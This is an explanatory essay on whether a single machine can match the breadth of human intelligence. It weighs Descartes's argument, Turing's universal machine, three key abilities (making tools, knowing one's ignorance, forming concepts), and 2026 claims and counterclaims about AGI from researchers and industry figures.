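# Whether a single machine can match the breadth of human intelligence: discovering tools, knowing what it knows, and forming new concepts

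## What the question asks

A person can cook a meal, follow a legal dispute, mend a chair and learn a trade that did not exist when she left school. Machines have long beaten people at single tasks, but for most of history each machine did only one job or a few. Philosophers asked whether one machine could have a person's breadth long before anyone had built a computer. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same question about working systems, often under the name of artificial general intelligence. Much of the disagreement is about how much a machine can do without further help from its makers. Three abilities bear directly on this: finding methods that nobody gave it, representing what it knows and does not know, and forming new concepts from the ones it has.

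### Descartes's argument

The French philosopher René Descartes gave the classic argument against such a machine in his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637. He imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and proposed two ways of telling them apart from us. First, a machine might utter words when touched, such as asking what the person wanted or crying out that it was hurt, but it could not answer sensibly whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. Second, a machine might do some things as well as a person or better, but it would fail at others in ways that showed it worked by the arrangement of its parts and without understanding.

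Descartes supports both tests with the same argument. He calls reason "a universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation, whereas a machine's parts need a particular arrangement for each action. No machine has room for enough arrangements to cover every kind of situation in life, so he concludes that no single machine could act well in all of them.

In *God's Machines*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008) takes Descartes's phrase *moralement impossible* to mean impossible for all practical purposes. On that reading, Descartes was predicting what engineers could build, not offering a proof, and later engineering could show him wrong. Wheeler also shows that Descartes allowed his machines some learning. In Descartes's account of the body, the fluid that runs through the nerves reshapes the passages of the brain, so that past events alter later responses. A machine that learns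 therefore does not by itself refute him. Descartes's machine was a bundle of special-purpose parts, each able to adapt only within its own kind of task, and he doubted that anyone could fit enough of them into one machine.

### What the stored program changed

Copeland and Proudfoot explain in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* that operators of two early electronic computers, the British Colossus (1944) and the American ENIAC (1945), had to re-route cables and set switches by hand for each new job. The English mathematician Alan Turing had already described a solution in 1936. His abstract machine has a scanner that moves along a limitless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a table of instructions. For a *universal* machine, he wrote one fixed table that makes the scanner read a second table, coded on the tape, and carry it out. To give the machine a different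 task, a user only has to change the tape. The first electronic computer to store its program in this way ran in Manchester on 21 June 1948.

This removes the premise that each kind of action needs its own arrangement of parts, because one fixed arrangement can carry out any task that someone can write down as a step-by-step procedure. In *The Emotion Machine*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (2005) concluded that Descartes had found a limit of old-fashioned machines, not of machines in general. He added that a stored program can change itself, so a machine could keep extending its own abilities.

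Wheeler thinks this reply is too quick. A general-purpose machine that can access everything it has stored must still find the few relevant items in time to act. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot drags a wagon out of a room to save the power supply on it, but fails to work out that the bomb on the same wagon will come too. An improved robot checks every side effect of every plan and so never moves. Philosophers call this the frame problem. Rules of thumb about relevance do not obviously solve it, because the machine must then find the relevant rule. Wheeler wrote before today's AI systems existed, and their record has weakened his objection. But the objection does show that a machine able to run any program may still lack a program for acting sensibly.

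### Who supplies the programs

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) says that a universal machine must be "programmed afresh" for each machine it mimics. Ada Lovelace had raised this as an objection in 1843, writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could originate nothing and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that if any machine of the relevant kind can originate something, then a universal machine with enough memory and speed can too, given a suitable program. That is correct, but it leaves open how anyone would get that program.

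Turing wanted a program that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at that rate some sixty people might write it in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. Rewards and punishments would do part of the teaching, but the teacher would also need a language, because a pupil taught only by reward and punishment gets roughly one piece of information from each. In a 1947 London lecture, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* quotes, Turing had already said that a machine could learn from experience by being allowed to alter its own instructions.

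Teaching a machine leaves the question open, because people still design the machine and its lessons. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, lists what people contribute to a modern AI system: the training data, the design of the network, the choice of problems, the measure of success, the feedback, and the wording of each request. The only contribution he credits to the machine is adjusting its internal numbers. He concludes that people solve most of the problem before the machine starts.

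The list is a useful inventory, but it proves less than he wants, because people also inherit most of what they know. Nobody works out arithmetic or the alphabet alone, and Turing asked who could be sure that his own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. If a large inheritance does not disqualify a person, it cannot disqualify a machine. The relevant test is how each handles problems that its inheritance does not cover. A system confined to the methods, the picture of itself and the concepts that its makers supplied may be very broad, but it cannot go beyond what they foresaw until they add more. The three abilities would let it go further on its own.

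### The three abilities

Suppose a woman who knows only locks that take keys finds a different kind on a shed door. It has a metal shackle and four rings marked with letters, but no keyhole.

**Making a tool.** A tool here means any reusable method for solving problems, such as a program, a rule of thumb, a proof technique or a physical device. If the woman fetches bolt cutters or follows a neighbour's instructions, she is using a tool, however well she chooses it. If she pulls on the shackle while turning the rings, feels one bind at a certain letter, and works out that she can settle the rings one at a time this way, she has made a tool that she can use on other locks of the same kind. Trying all 456,976 settings, with 26 letters on each ring, is a third case, because success would give her the code for one lock and no shortcut for any other.

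Roitblat draws the same contrast with a puzzle about a chessboard. Two squares of the same colour are removed from opposite corners, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62. A computer could try the arrangements one by one, but there are many to try, since even a whole board has over 12 million complete coverings. Alternatively, the solver could notice that every domino must cover one square of each colour, so no covering exists, because the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The same reasoning settles larger boards at once and helps with many other tiling problems.

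**Knowing that one does not know.** If a woman tugs at a lock for twenty minutes and goes home, anyone watching can see that she did not know how to open it, but her failure does not show that she knew this herself. To know it, she must have, before or during the attempt, some internal sign of what she is missing, for example that she knows what the lock is for but not what its letters do. The sign has to vary with the facts, so someone who says "I could be wrong" about every lock, including her own front door, tells us nothing about this one. It also has to guide what she does, such as whether she inspects the rings, asks the owner or leaves the lock alone. The sign can come in degrees, and these can be checked. She should open about eight in ten of the locks that she gives herself an 80% chance of opening.

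**Forming a concept.** The woman can correctly file the object under "padlock", but this only sorts a new case under an old heading. She forms a new concept if she arrives at the idea of a lock whose key is a piece of information. That idea groups the dial of a safe, a keypad and a password, although they look nothing alike. It also yields predictions that "padlock" does not: the owner can pass on the key by telephone, a thief can take it without removing anything, and changing the code shuts out everyone who knew the old one. She can also build on the idea, for instance by defining a lock that needs both a code and a metal key. A concept in this sense is a reusable unit of thought that groups cases and forms part of further definitions, rules and predictions, so merely giving a collection of objects a new name does not count.

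Someone can have one of these three abilities without the others. She might hit on the trick with the shackle and have no idea why it works, or see exactly what she does not know and never find it out. The abilities are also hard to infer from results. An observer who sees the open lock cannot tell whether she worked out the method, remembered it from a film or guessed the code. Roitblat makes this point about AI tests in general, arguing that it is a logical fallacy to infer the method from the success, since several methods could have produced it.

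### How current systems work

Much of the present argument is about language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network is a large calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens s₁ to sₙ, the network computes a probability for each possible next token, written p(sₙ₊₁ | s₁ … sₙ). Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next, adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The result is called a base model. To generate text, a program uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens picked at each step.

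A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions or finishing a job, so developers train it further, in part by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is close to Turing's scheme of rewards and punishments, but the narrowness he worried about matters less here because the model has already learned a great deal from text.

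A model can use the information in its weights and in its context, which is the limited amount of text it can process at once. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during use, so whatever a model works out in one session is lost with the context unless something stores it.

An agent is a model running in a loop. The model produces an action, such as a command to run a program. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the command and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to choose its next action. The harness can also save notes and bring them back later.

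*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) observes that language models appear to do exactly what Descartes declared inconceivable in his first test. *Language and Thought* (2025) calls them the only AI systems with substantial success at reasoning across domains, but its bar for success is low. The models need only go beyond memorisation and regularly make reasonably good inferences about a wide range of subjects. The evidence also calls for caution because, until recently, only people produced fluent language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that readers are strongly tempted to see beliefs and understanding behind such output.

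The ability to run any program implies little about a machine's breadth. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, wrote out a universal computer as 1,857 rules, each of which reads two symbols and appends one or two. An automated search then found a prompt under which Llama 4, a model published by Meta, carried out every rule correctly. Given a text memory that can grow without limit, the model can therefore execute any algorithm. So can untrained networks with random weights, once a separately trained encoder and decoder translate the symbols into inputs that happen to produce the right responses. The researchers infer that training adds no computational power and instead makes the machine easier to program. For the question of breadth, the situation is the same as Turing's. The ability to run any program is easy to obtain,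 and the researchers supplied the rules in these experiments.

### What counts as one machine

"A single machine" can mean one trained network, with fixed weights and nothing outside its context. Such a network might well work out the trick with the shackle from a description of the lettered lock, but it would have to work it out again in every new session.

"A single machine" can also mean a network together with its harness and stored notes. This system can write down a trick it has discovered, or save a program it wrote, and use it again later. Excluding the notes would hold the machine to a stricter standard than people, who keep notebooks, and Turing himself modelled computation on a clerk with an unlimited supply of paper. Routines that the agent devised and stored count as the system's own, but credit for methods written into the harness, such as a list of ways to open locks or an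 order to check every answer twice, belongs to the programmers.

On the loosest reading, the machine is a group of different models connected by software, perhaps one that handles images, one that handles language and one that steers a mechanical arm. This is closest to what Descartes had in mind, a bundle of special-purpose parts, and his doubt applies fully if engineers must build and attach a new model for each new kind of problem. His doubt would not apply if the group could train or assemble the missing model itself, because the problems it could handle would no longer depend on how many parts its makers included.

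## The view that machines already have human breadth

Some researchers hold that language models already have the breadth that Descartes thought no machine could reach. In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks conclude that current models amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by reasonable standards. Their fields are philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science.

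### The argument from equal standards

Chen and his colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and ask how we recognize it in one another. We judge by what people say and do and by the problems they solve, they argue, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. "The same applies to artificial systems," they write, in a passage that appears in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report with readers' comments on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

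They define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance within them. They give no exact threshold for "sufficient" because they think any would be arbitrary. Instead, they rely on clear cases, such as a person, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it however well it calculates.

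They then drop four requirements, which Johnson lists in the University of California's account of the commentary. A generally intelligent system need not be perfect, because even experts have gaps in their own fields. It need not master everything, because no person does. It need not work like a human brain, and it need not outdo people, since that would be superintelligence.

The four compare the models with this standard by sorting the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, named after Turing's test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, problem solving at doctoral level in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that leading large language models (LLMs) have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair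 to demand the third of a machine because few people reach it. Chen writes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

Agüera y Arcas of Google and Norvig of Stanford University defended the same conclusion earlier, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), but saw a difficulty with exams. They point out that when a person passes a well-made law exam, we infer that she can also handle a range of related questions. A model's pass supports a weaker inference, because developers often tune models to the kinds of question in the exam. Holding people and machines to an equal standard therefore does not mean giving equal scores equal weight. The evidence for breadth has to come largely from tasks that the developers did not train for.

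### Replies to objections

Some critics object that AI models lack something every person has, such as a model of the world. Chen and his three colleagues reply that having a world model takes only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. By that test, a system has a model of the lettered lock if it can tell whether the lock would open with one ring out of place. This reply will not persuade anyone who thinks a system can give right answers without understanding. The four also answer critics who say that the models know only words, arguing that language is our most powerful means of compressing knowledge about reality.

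Another objection is that language models have no bodies. The four answer that people would call an alien intelligent if it had no body and spoke to us by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for dealing with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, finds this inconsistent with the common definition of general intelligence that the four start from, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, so the alien might be very intelligent and still not meet that definition. *Turing cycles* (2026) contains a related complaint, that the four move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms were the same. Story's objection counts against any claim that language models have the full breadth of a person, who can mend a chair as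 well as explain how to, but not against a narrower claim about work that people do in words or at a computer.

The four accept that models do not set their own goals, and that even agents typically start only when a user gives them a task. But they think a system can be intelligent without acting on its own initiative, like the Oracle of Delphi, which answered when people asked. Will Conner, another commenter, suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting while pursuing them. The oracle example does not answer this point, because an oracle depends on someone else to work out what to ask. An agent comes closer to what Conner describes, because if it were told only to open a shed, it could set itself the goal of finding out what the letters on the lock do.

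Models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. The four reply that this is becoming rarer, and that people also have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands an error-free machine. Another complaint in the comments is that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers may be weak, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Pointing out that people also make mistakes doesn't answer this complaint, which is about not knowing where one's errors lie.

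Finally, children learn concepts from a few examples, while models need vast amounts of data. The four answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took one. That is true of chess, where the rules stay the same and both players have already mastered the game. But a person's breadth includes learning new trades, and slow learning is a handicap there. The reply therefore works only if models can learn new tasks quickly after training.

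### Language as the general task

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think that machines can already match the breadth of human intelligence. Their argument relies on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from a description or a few examples in its context. For example, they invent the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". A user can define the word and ask a model for more pairs, although no engineer prepared the model for that task. By contrast, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could do only what its engineers had in mind.

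This ability to take instructions is one of five ways in which they consider the models general. The other four are the range of topics, tasks, languages and modalities (kinds of input and output, such as text, images and sound) that the models can handle. They admit that the models of 2023 made simple arithmetic mistakes, but compare them to ENIAC, which was already a general-purpose computer, although later ones far exceeded it in speed, memory and reliability.

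The comparison usefully separates how general a machine is from how good it is. It also raises again the question of who supplies the programs. ENIAC could do any computing job that someone had set up for it, and a language model can attempt any task that someone has described to it. Describing a task is far less work than programming it, so the model contributes much more, but the user may still be supplying the idea that matters. The claim also covers only information tasks that people can pose and answer in language, and whose results someone can measure.

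In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas explained, in Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, why training on text should produce such breadth. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, by analogy with computer science, where an efficient solution to one "complete" problem would yield an efficient solution to every problem in its class. Predicting the next word well requires knowledge of whatever the text is about. A system that predicts how a story about the shed door goes on must have learned something about locks. A model that has mastered language can also use other programs for tasks it does poorly.

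Musser notes that some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning. That is a reasonable answer, but he has not shown enough to justify the word "complete". Computer scientists prove that a problem is complete by showing how to convert every other problem in the class into it. Agüera y Arcas observes instead that the range of tasks one could ask a model to do becomes open-ended, but a model can take a request as input and still fail at the task.

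### What Brockman and Huang claimed

The view gained prominent supporters when OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman, the company's president, told reporters "I think we're there" and left readers to decide for themselves. R&D World reported that he had told an interviewer earlier in the year that he was "70 to 80% there". At the launch briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

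Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, an AGI works largely on its own and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the company made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

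Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. This was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, and between the two he had dismissed the milestone as senseless on an Nvidia earnings call. The first time, his working definition of AGI was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

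In the September press accounts, neither man tied his claim to a definition or a test, although Astra came with very high scores on several benchmarks. Both also have a commercial interest in the claim. Their statements therefore add little to the argument of Chen and his colleagues, who at least define general intelligence and say what would count as evidence of it. Brockman did make clear what he counts as one machine. In a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch, he treated it as a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in written notes.

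### Whether behaviour is enough

Chen and his colleagues infer intelligence from what a machine does. Critics trace this to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Agüera y Arcas holds a version of functionalism. According to a summary by Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, he regards intelligence as a kind of prediction that can run on any material, so language models are intelligent and do not merely imitate intelligence.

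Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues that inferring thought from humanlike text is circular. Engineers build a language model to produce text that resembles a thinking person's work, so anyone who treats the resemblance as a sign of thought is judging the system by the standard used to build it. A pass shows only that the engineers succeeded. This objection is strong against tests of conversation, which show how well a machine produces the signs of thought. In a March 2025 Turing test that Johnson mentions, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the real people.

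A functionalist can accept this argument about fluency but reject it about results. Whether a program runs doesn't depend on how human it looks, and Salvaggio grants that a machine whose code works is functional for coding. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig add that good tests contain new questions that nobody could answer from memory, which is also how teachers find out whether students have understood. Such tests avoid the circularity as long as they differ from the training. But reinforcement learning often uses mathematical problems, so success on similar problems is again partly a sign that the training worked.

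The philosopher Edward Feser objects to the inference itself, holding that we cannot tell intelligence from a simulation of it by behaviour. On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin supports a similar conclusion with an old example, an enormous table that lists a sensible reply for every possible typed conversation. A machine that looked up its replies there would converse as well as a person, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the people who filled in the table. Maudlin adds that we know more about people than their behaviour, for instance that they have human brains and are not reading the answers off a phone. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance until she learns that someone has been making convincing fakes.

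Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject any criticism that requires a system to be built in a certain way. They say that if passing a test is not sufficient, the test needs to be changed. But no change could exclude Maudlin's table, because by definition it contains a good reply to everything. A better functionalist reply is that the table lacks the right inner workings, since nothing in it combines information to reach an answer. No one could build the table either, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe has only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that answers a vast range of new questions well must therefore produce its answers without storing a reply to every possible question.

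Maudlin considers size irrelevant because, he argues, language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller. But that assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show. His stronger argument is that how a machine produces its answers is relevant evidence, which Chen and his colleagues leave out when they judge by behaviour alone. The dispute matters less for breadth than for intelligence. If a simulation could deal with every new kind of lock that a person can, it would match the person's breadth with locks, whatever we called the process inside it.

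### What the view has to show about the three abilities

Defenders of this view can fairly ask that machines be compared with ordinary people, since few people make scientific breakthroughs. The right comparison is then with the woman who works out the lettered lock. But working out the lock took more than answering questions on many subjects, so good exam results do not establish that a machine could do it.

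A model could score highly in many fields by choosing well from a large stock of inherited methods. Defenders of this view have to show that models also find reusable methods of their own, and that a model's uncertainty matches how likely it is to be wrong and guides what it does. They also need cases in which a model forms a useful new concept by itself and builds on it. People invented the concept of equiantonyms, and the model only had to apply it.

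## The view that machines can get there but still lack something

Many researchers who doubt that AGI has arrived still expect a machine to match the breadth of human intelligence one day. They think current designs lack something, but they disagree about what. Their proposals include a more efficient way of learning, a model of the physical world, learning from the machine's own experience, and explicit symbols.

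### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of general intelligence, thinks his field has confused intelligence with skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he points out that developers can make a system skilled at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much experience it had, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience.

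Suppose two machines start with the same knowledge of mechanical objects, and neither has been tried on a lettered lock. Each practises on three such locks for an hour, then tries twenty new ones. If one opens eighteen and the other opens five, Chollet would call the first more intelligent. Suppose a third machine opens all twenty because its makers gave it a program for lettered locks. It has the most skill, but the intelligence behind that skill belongs to its makers.

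For each task, Chollet's measure is roughly

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over all the tasks, with more weight on the ones we value. He expresses the last three quantities through the lengths of computer programs. Take the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while it practises. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that would still be missing if one had only the initial system and the simplest program that handles every practice case.

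Chollet uses points on a line to show why the simplest program may not be enough. A learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule is that only positive numbers are labeled "true", but the next point, −0.1, is also labeled "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have given the right answer.

Under this formula, built-in knowledge of a task lowers a system's score in two ways, by increasing the priors and by reducing the generalization difficulty. Nobody can compute such program lengths exactly, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring machines. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our everyday idea of intelligence is only efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet does not claim to have found the one true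 definition.

His diagnosis is mainly about how tools are made. He distinguishes a system that generates programs from the programs themselves, and attributes intelligence only to the system. On this view, a chess program is a tool, and what matters is who or what made it.

Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reprints an older podcast remark in which Chollet called language models a dead end on the way to AGI. In spring 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, his foundation's new test made up of games without instructions. Chollet said then that a rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores rose in September, when GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's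 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, describes the result as meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

The result is hard to interpret under the 2019 definition. Using few actions means needing little experience of the game, but everything Astra learned in training counts as prior knowledge, and the score isn't adjusted for that. Chollet wrote in 2019 that such a test should not be used on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes. Astra may be a very efficient learner, or it may start with so much relevant knowledge that it has little left to learn.

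### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun left his post as chief AI scientist at Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build what he thinks language models lack, a learned model of the physical world. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* explains his reasoning. A teenager can learn the basics of driving in about 20 hours because she already knows what would happen if she steered into a wall. A machine without that knowledge has to crash thousands of times in simulation.

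A world model in LeCun's sense takes a situation and a possible action and predicts what would happen next. A machine could use it to predict the results of possible plans, compare them with its goal, and carry out the most promising plan. But most of what a camera records is unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the movement of leaves behind the shed. LeCun's design, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), does not try to reproduce such details. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde*, the network learns abstract representations that keep the essentials of a scene. A good representation of the lock would keep the positions of the rings and drop the leaves.

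LeCun's diagnosis concerns both concepts and tools. Deciding what a representation should keep is close to forming a concept, because a good representation groups situations that look different but behave alike. A machine that plans with a model built on such representations might also find methods that nobody had shown it.

Chen and his colleagues would reply that a language model already has a world model if it correctly predicts what would happen in changed circumstances. LeCun doubts that text can teach a machine enough for that. Astra's results in September evidently did not change his mind. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he repeated that the next breakthrough will not come from language models, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He granted that they do very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but pointed out that nobody has built a car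 that drives itself everywhere or a robot that does a job without training.

LeCun's examples show that machines are far behind people in physical work, but the cause could be a shortage of recorded movement to learn from rather than the choice to start from language models. His alternative is also unproven. In the spring, AMI Labs had given no definite date for its first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

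### Errors that multiply

LeCun has another argument against language models. They produce text one token at a time, so he expects their errors to accumulate exponentially. Suppose every token has the same chance e of being a mistake that ruins the answer, and nothing that comes later can repair it. An answer of n tokens is then right only if all n avoid such a mistake, which has probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

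If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are too strong. A model can correct a mistake and continue from the corrected step. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and an answer of 100 tokens is right about 90% of the time. At 1,000 tokens the figure is back to 37%, so repairing a fixed share of mistakes only delays the decline.

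Checking the finished answer helps more. If a model has a 37% chance of success on each independent attempt, and a program can reliably recognise a correct answer, the chance of finding one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or about 99%. People depend on checking too. Mathematicians would rarely get a long proof right if they could never go back over their steps.

With these corrections, LeCun's argument is about whether a machine knows when it is wrong. The decline he describes returns wherever neither the model nor anything around it can detect a mistake. ARC Prize reports that Astra, in one set-up that let it run its own code, wrote a program to compare its predictions about a game with what then happened. A wrong prediction about a game shows up at once, but an error in a legal argument or a claim about history may not.

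### Learning from the machine's own experience

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, objects to language models because, in his view, developers put in their knowledge at design time and the models do not discover it themselves, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*. He wants agents that keep learning while in use. Current networks do this badly, because new information tends to overwrite what they learned earlier and they gradually lose the ability to learn.

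He presented his proposal, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), in a talk that Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) summarises. Every part of an OaK agent learns continually. Each weight has its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves after an error, and the agent adjusts these step sizes too. This would let some weights stay stable while others change quickly.

The agent builds its knowledge in a cycle of five steps, which MIT CSAIL lists in its announcement of a later lecture. A hypothetical agent could pull a shackle and turn rings, and would earn a reward whenever a lettered lock opened.

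1. It creates a feature, which is a signal computed from what it senses. One such feature might switch on whenever a ring binds.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of making that feature switch on.
3. By trial and error it learns a skill that solves the subproblem, such as pulling the shackle and turning one ring slowly until it stops. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a skill an option.
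4. It learns a model of the skill, which predicts the situation at the end. Here the model would predict that one more ring is in place.
5. It plans with the model. A plan to use the skill four times can replace a plan made of hundreds of small movements.

The agent can then combine old features into new ones, such as one for "two rings in place", and repeat the cycle at a higher level.

If it worked, OaK would provide two of the three abilities. The skill is a tool that the agent made for itself, and the feature is a simple concept that it can use to make predictions and build further features. But both depend on the first step, finding useful features, and nearly all the features an agent could compute would be useless. Sutton can explain what a machine would do with a good concept but not yet how it would find one. *Rich Sutton's OaK Architecture Summary* (2025) lists this as an unsolved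 problem, since present methods mostly generate candidates by rules of thumb and test them.

He has not softened his view of language models. At MIT in May 2026, he presented continual learning as the alternative to an approach he calls a "dead end" for superintelligence, the campus newspaper The Tech (2026) reported. He has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. The two call training on synthetic data (data generated by a program) "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Astra's success doesn't resolve his objection, because Astra kept what it learned in a game in its context and notes, while its weights stayed the same. The objection matters less to anyone who agrees with Brockman that where a system keeps its memories is a detail.

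### Passing on knowledge and testing it

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, made a related argument in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). People learn partly by picking up what others know and partly by acting on the world to find out what is true. Gopnik and her colleagues argue that language models learn only in the first way. They compare the models to writing, printing and libraries, which pass knowledge between people but do not investigate anything.

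The difference comes from the training goal. Suppose most writing about lettered locks contains the same mistake. A network that learns to predict text will do better by repeating the mistake, whereas a child who plays with a lock may discover that it is wrong. The argument is specifically about finding new tools, and the three psychologists supported it by testing whether children and models could find new uses for everyday objects.

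Their description fits a base model well, but it fits less well once developers add reinforcement learning, because a program that fails its tests earns no reward, however many people have written similar code. An agent can also do experiments. The ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, so a player can learn the rules only by acting and watching the result. Astra's success there is good evidence that a language model running as an agent can find things out for itself, which counts against the general form of the thesis.

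It does not show that such agents can do what scientists or even children do outside a game. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, as ARC Prize points out. Someone who investigates the real world often gets noisy results, and no designer has ensured that there is an answer to find.

### Explicit symbols and rules

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks need help from explicit symbols and rules, a combination known as neurosymbolic AI. A symbol can stand for anything of a certain kind, so a rule written in symbols also applies to new cases. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the player must move a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A single rule solves it for every n: move the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the others on top of it.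 A network trained on three-disc examples may reproduce the seven-move solution without having any rule that extends to four discs.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes an experiment at Tufts University that tested this. A system that combined a neural network for recognising patterns with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the task in 95% of trials, while the better of two robot-control models derived from language models managed 34%. On a four-block version that was new to the systems, the combined system succeeded in 78% of trials and neither robot-control model ever did. The planner relies on methods from classical AI, so the experiment supports the use of symbols but does not show that a machine can devise its own procedure for using them.

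*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a self-published experiment by Case and Danger, goes further and uses no neural networks. Its program looks for short rules that explain the example grids in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle test. The program solved about 13% of the public puzzles, at a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with a neural solver, it reached about 32% on a competition leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that the two approaches work better together, but combining two different solvers often helps, whatever methods they use.

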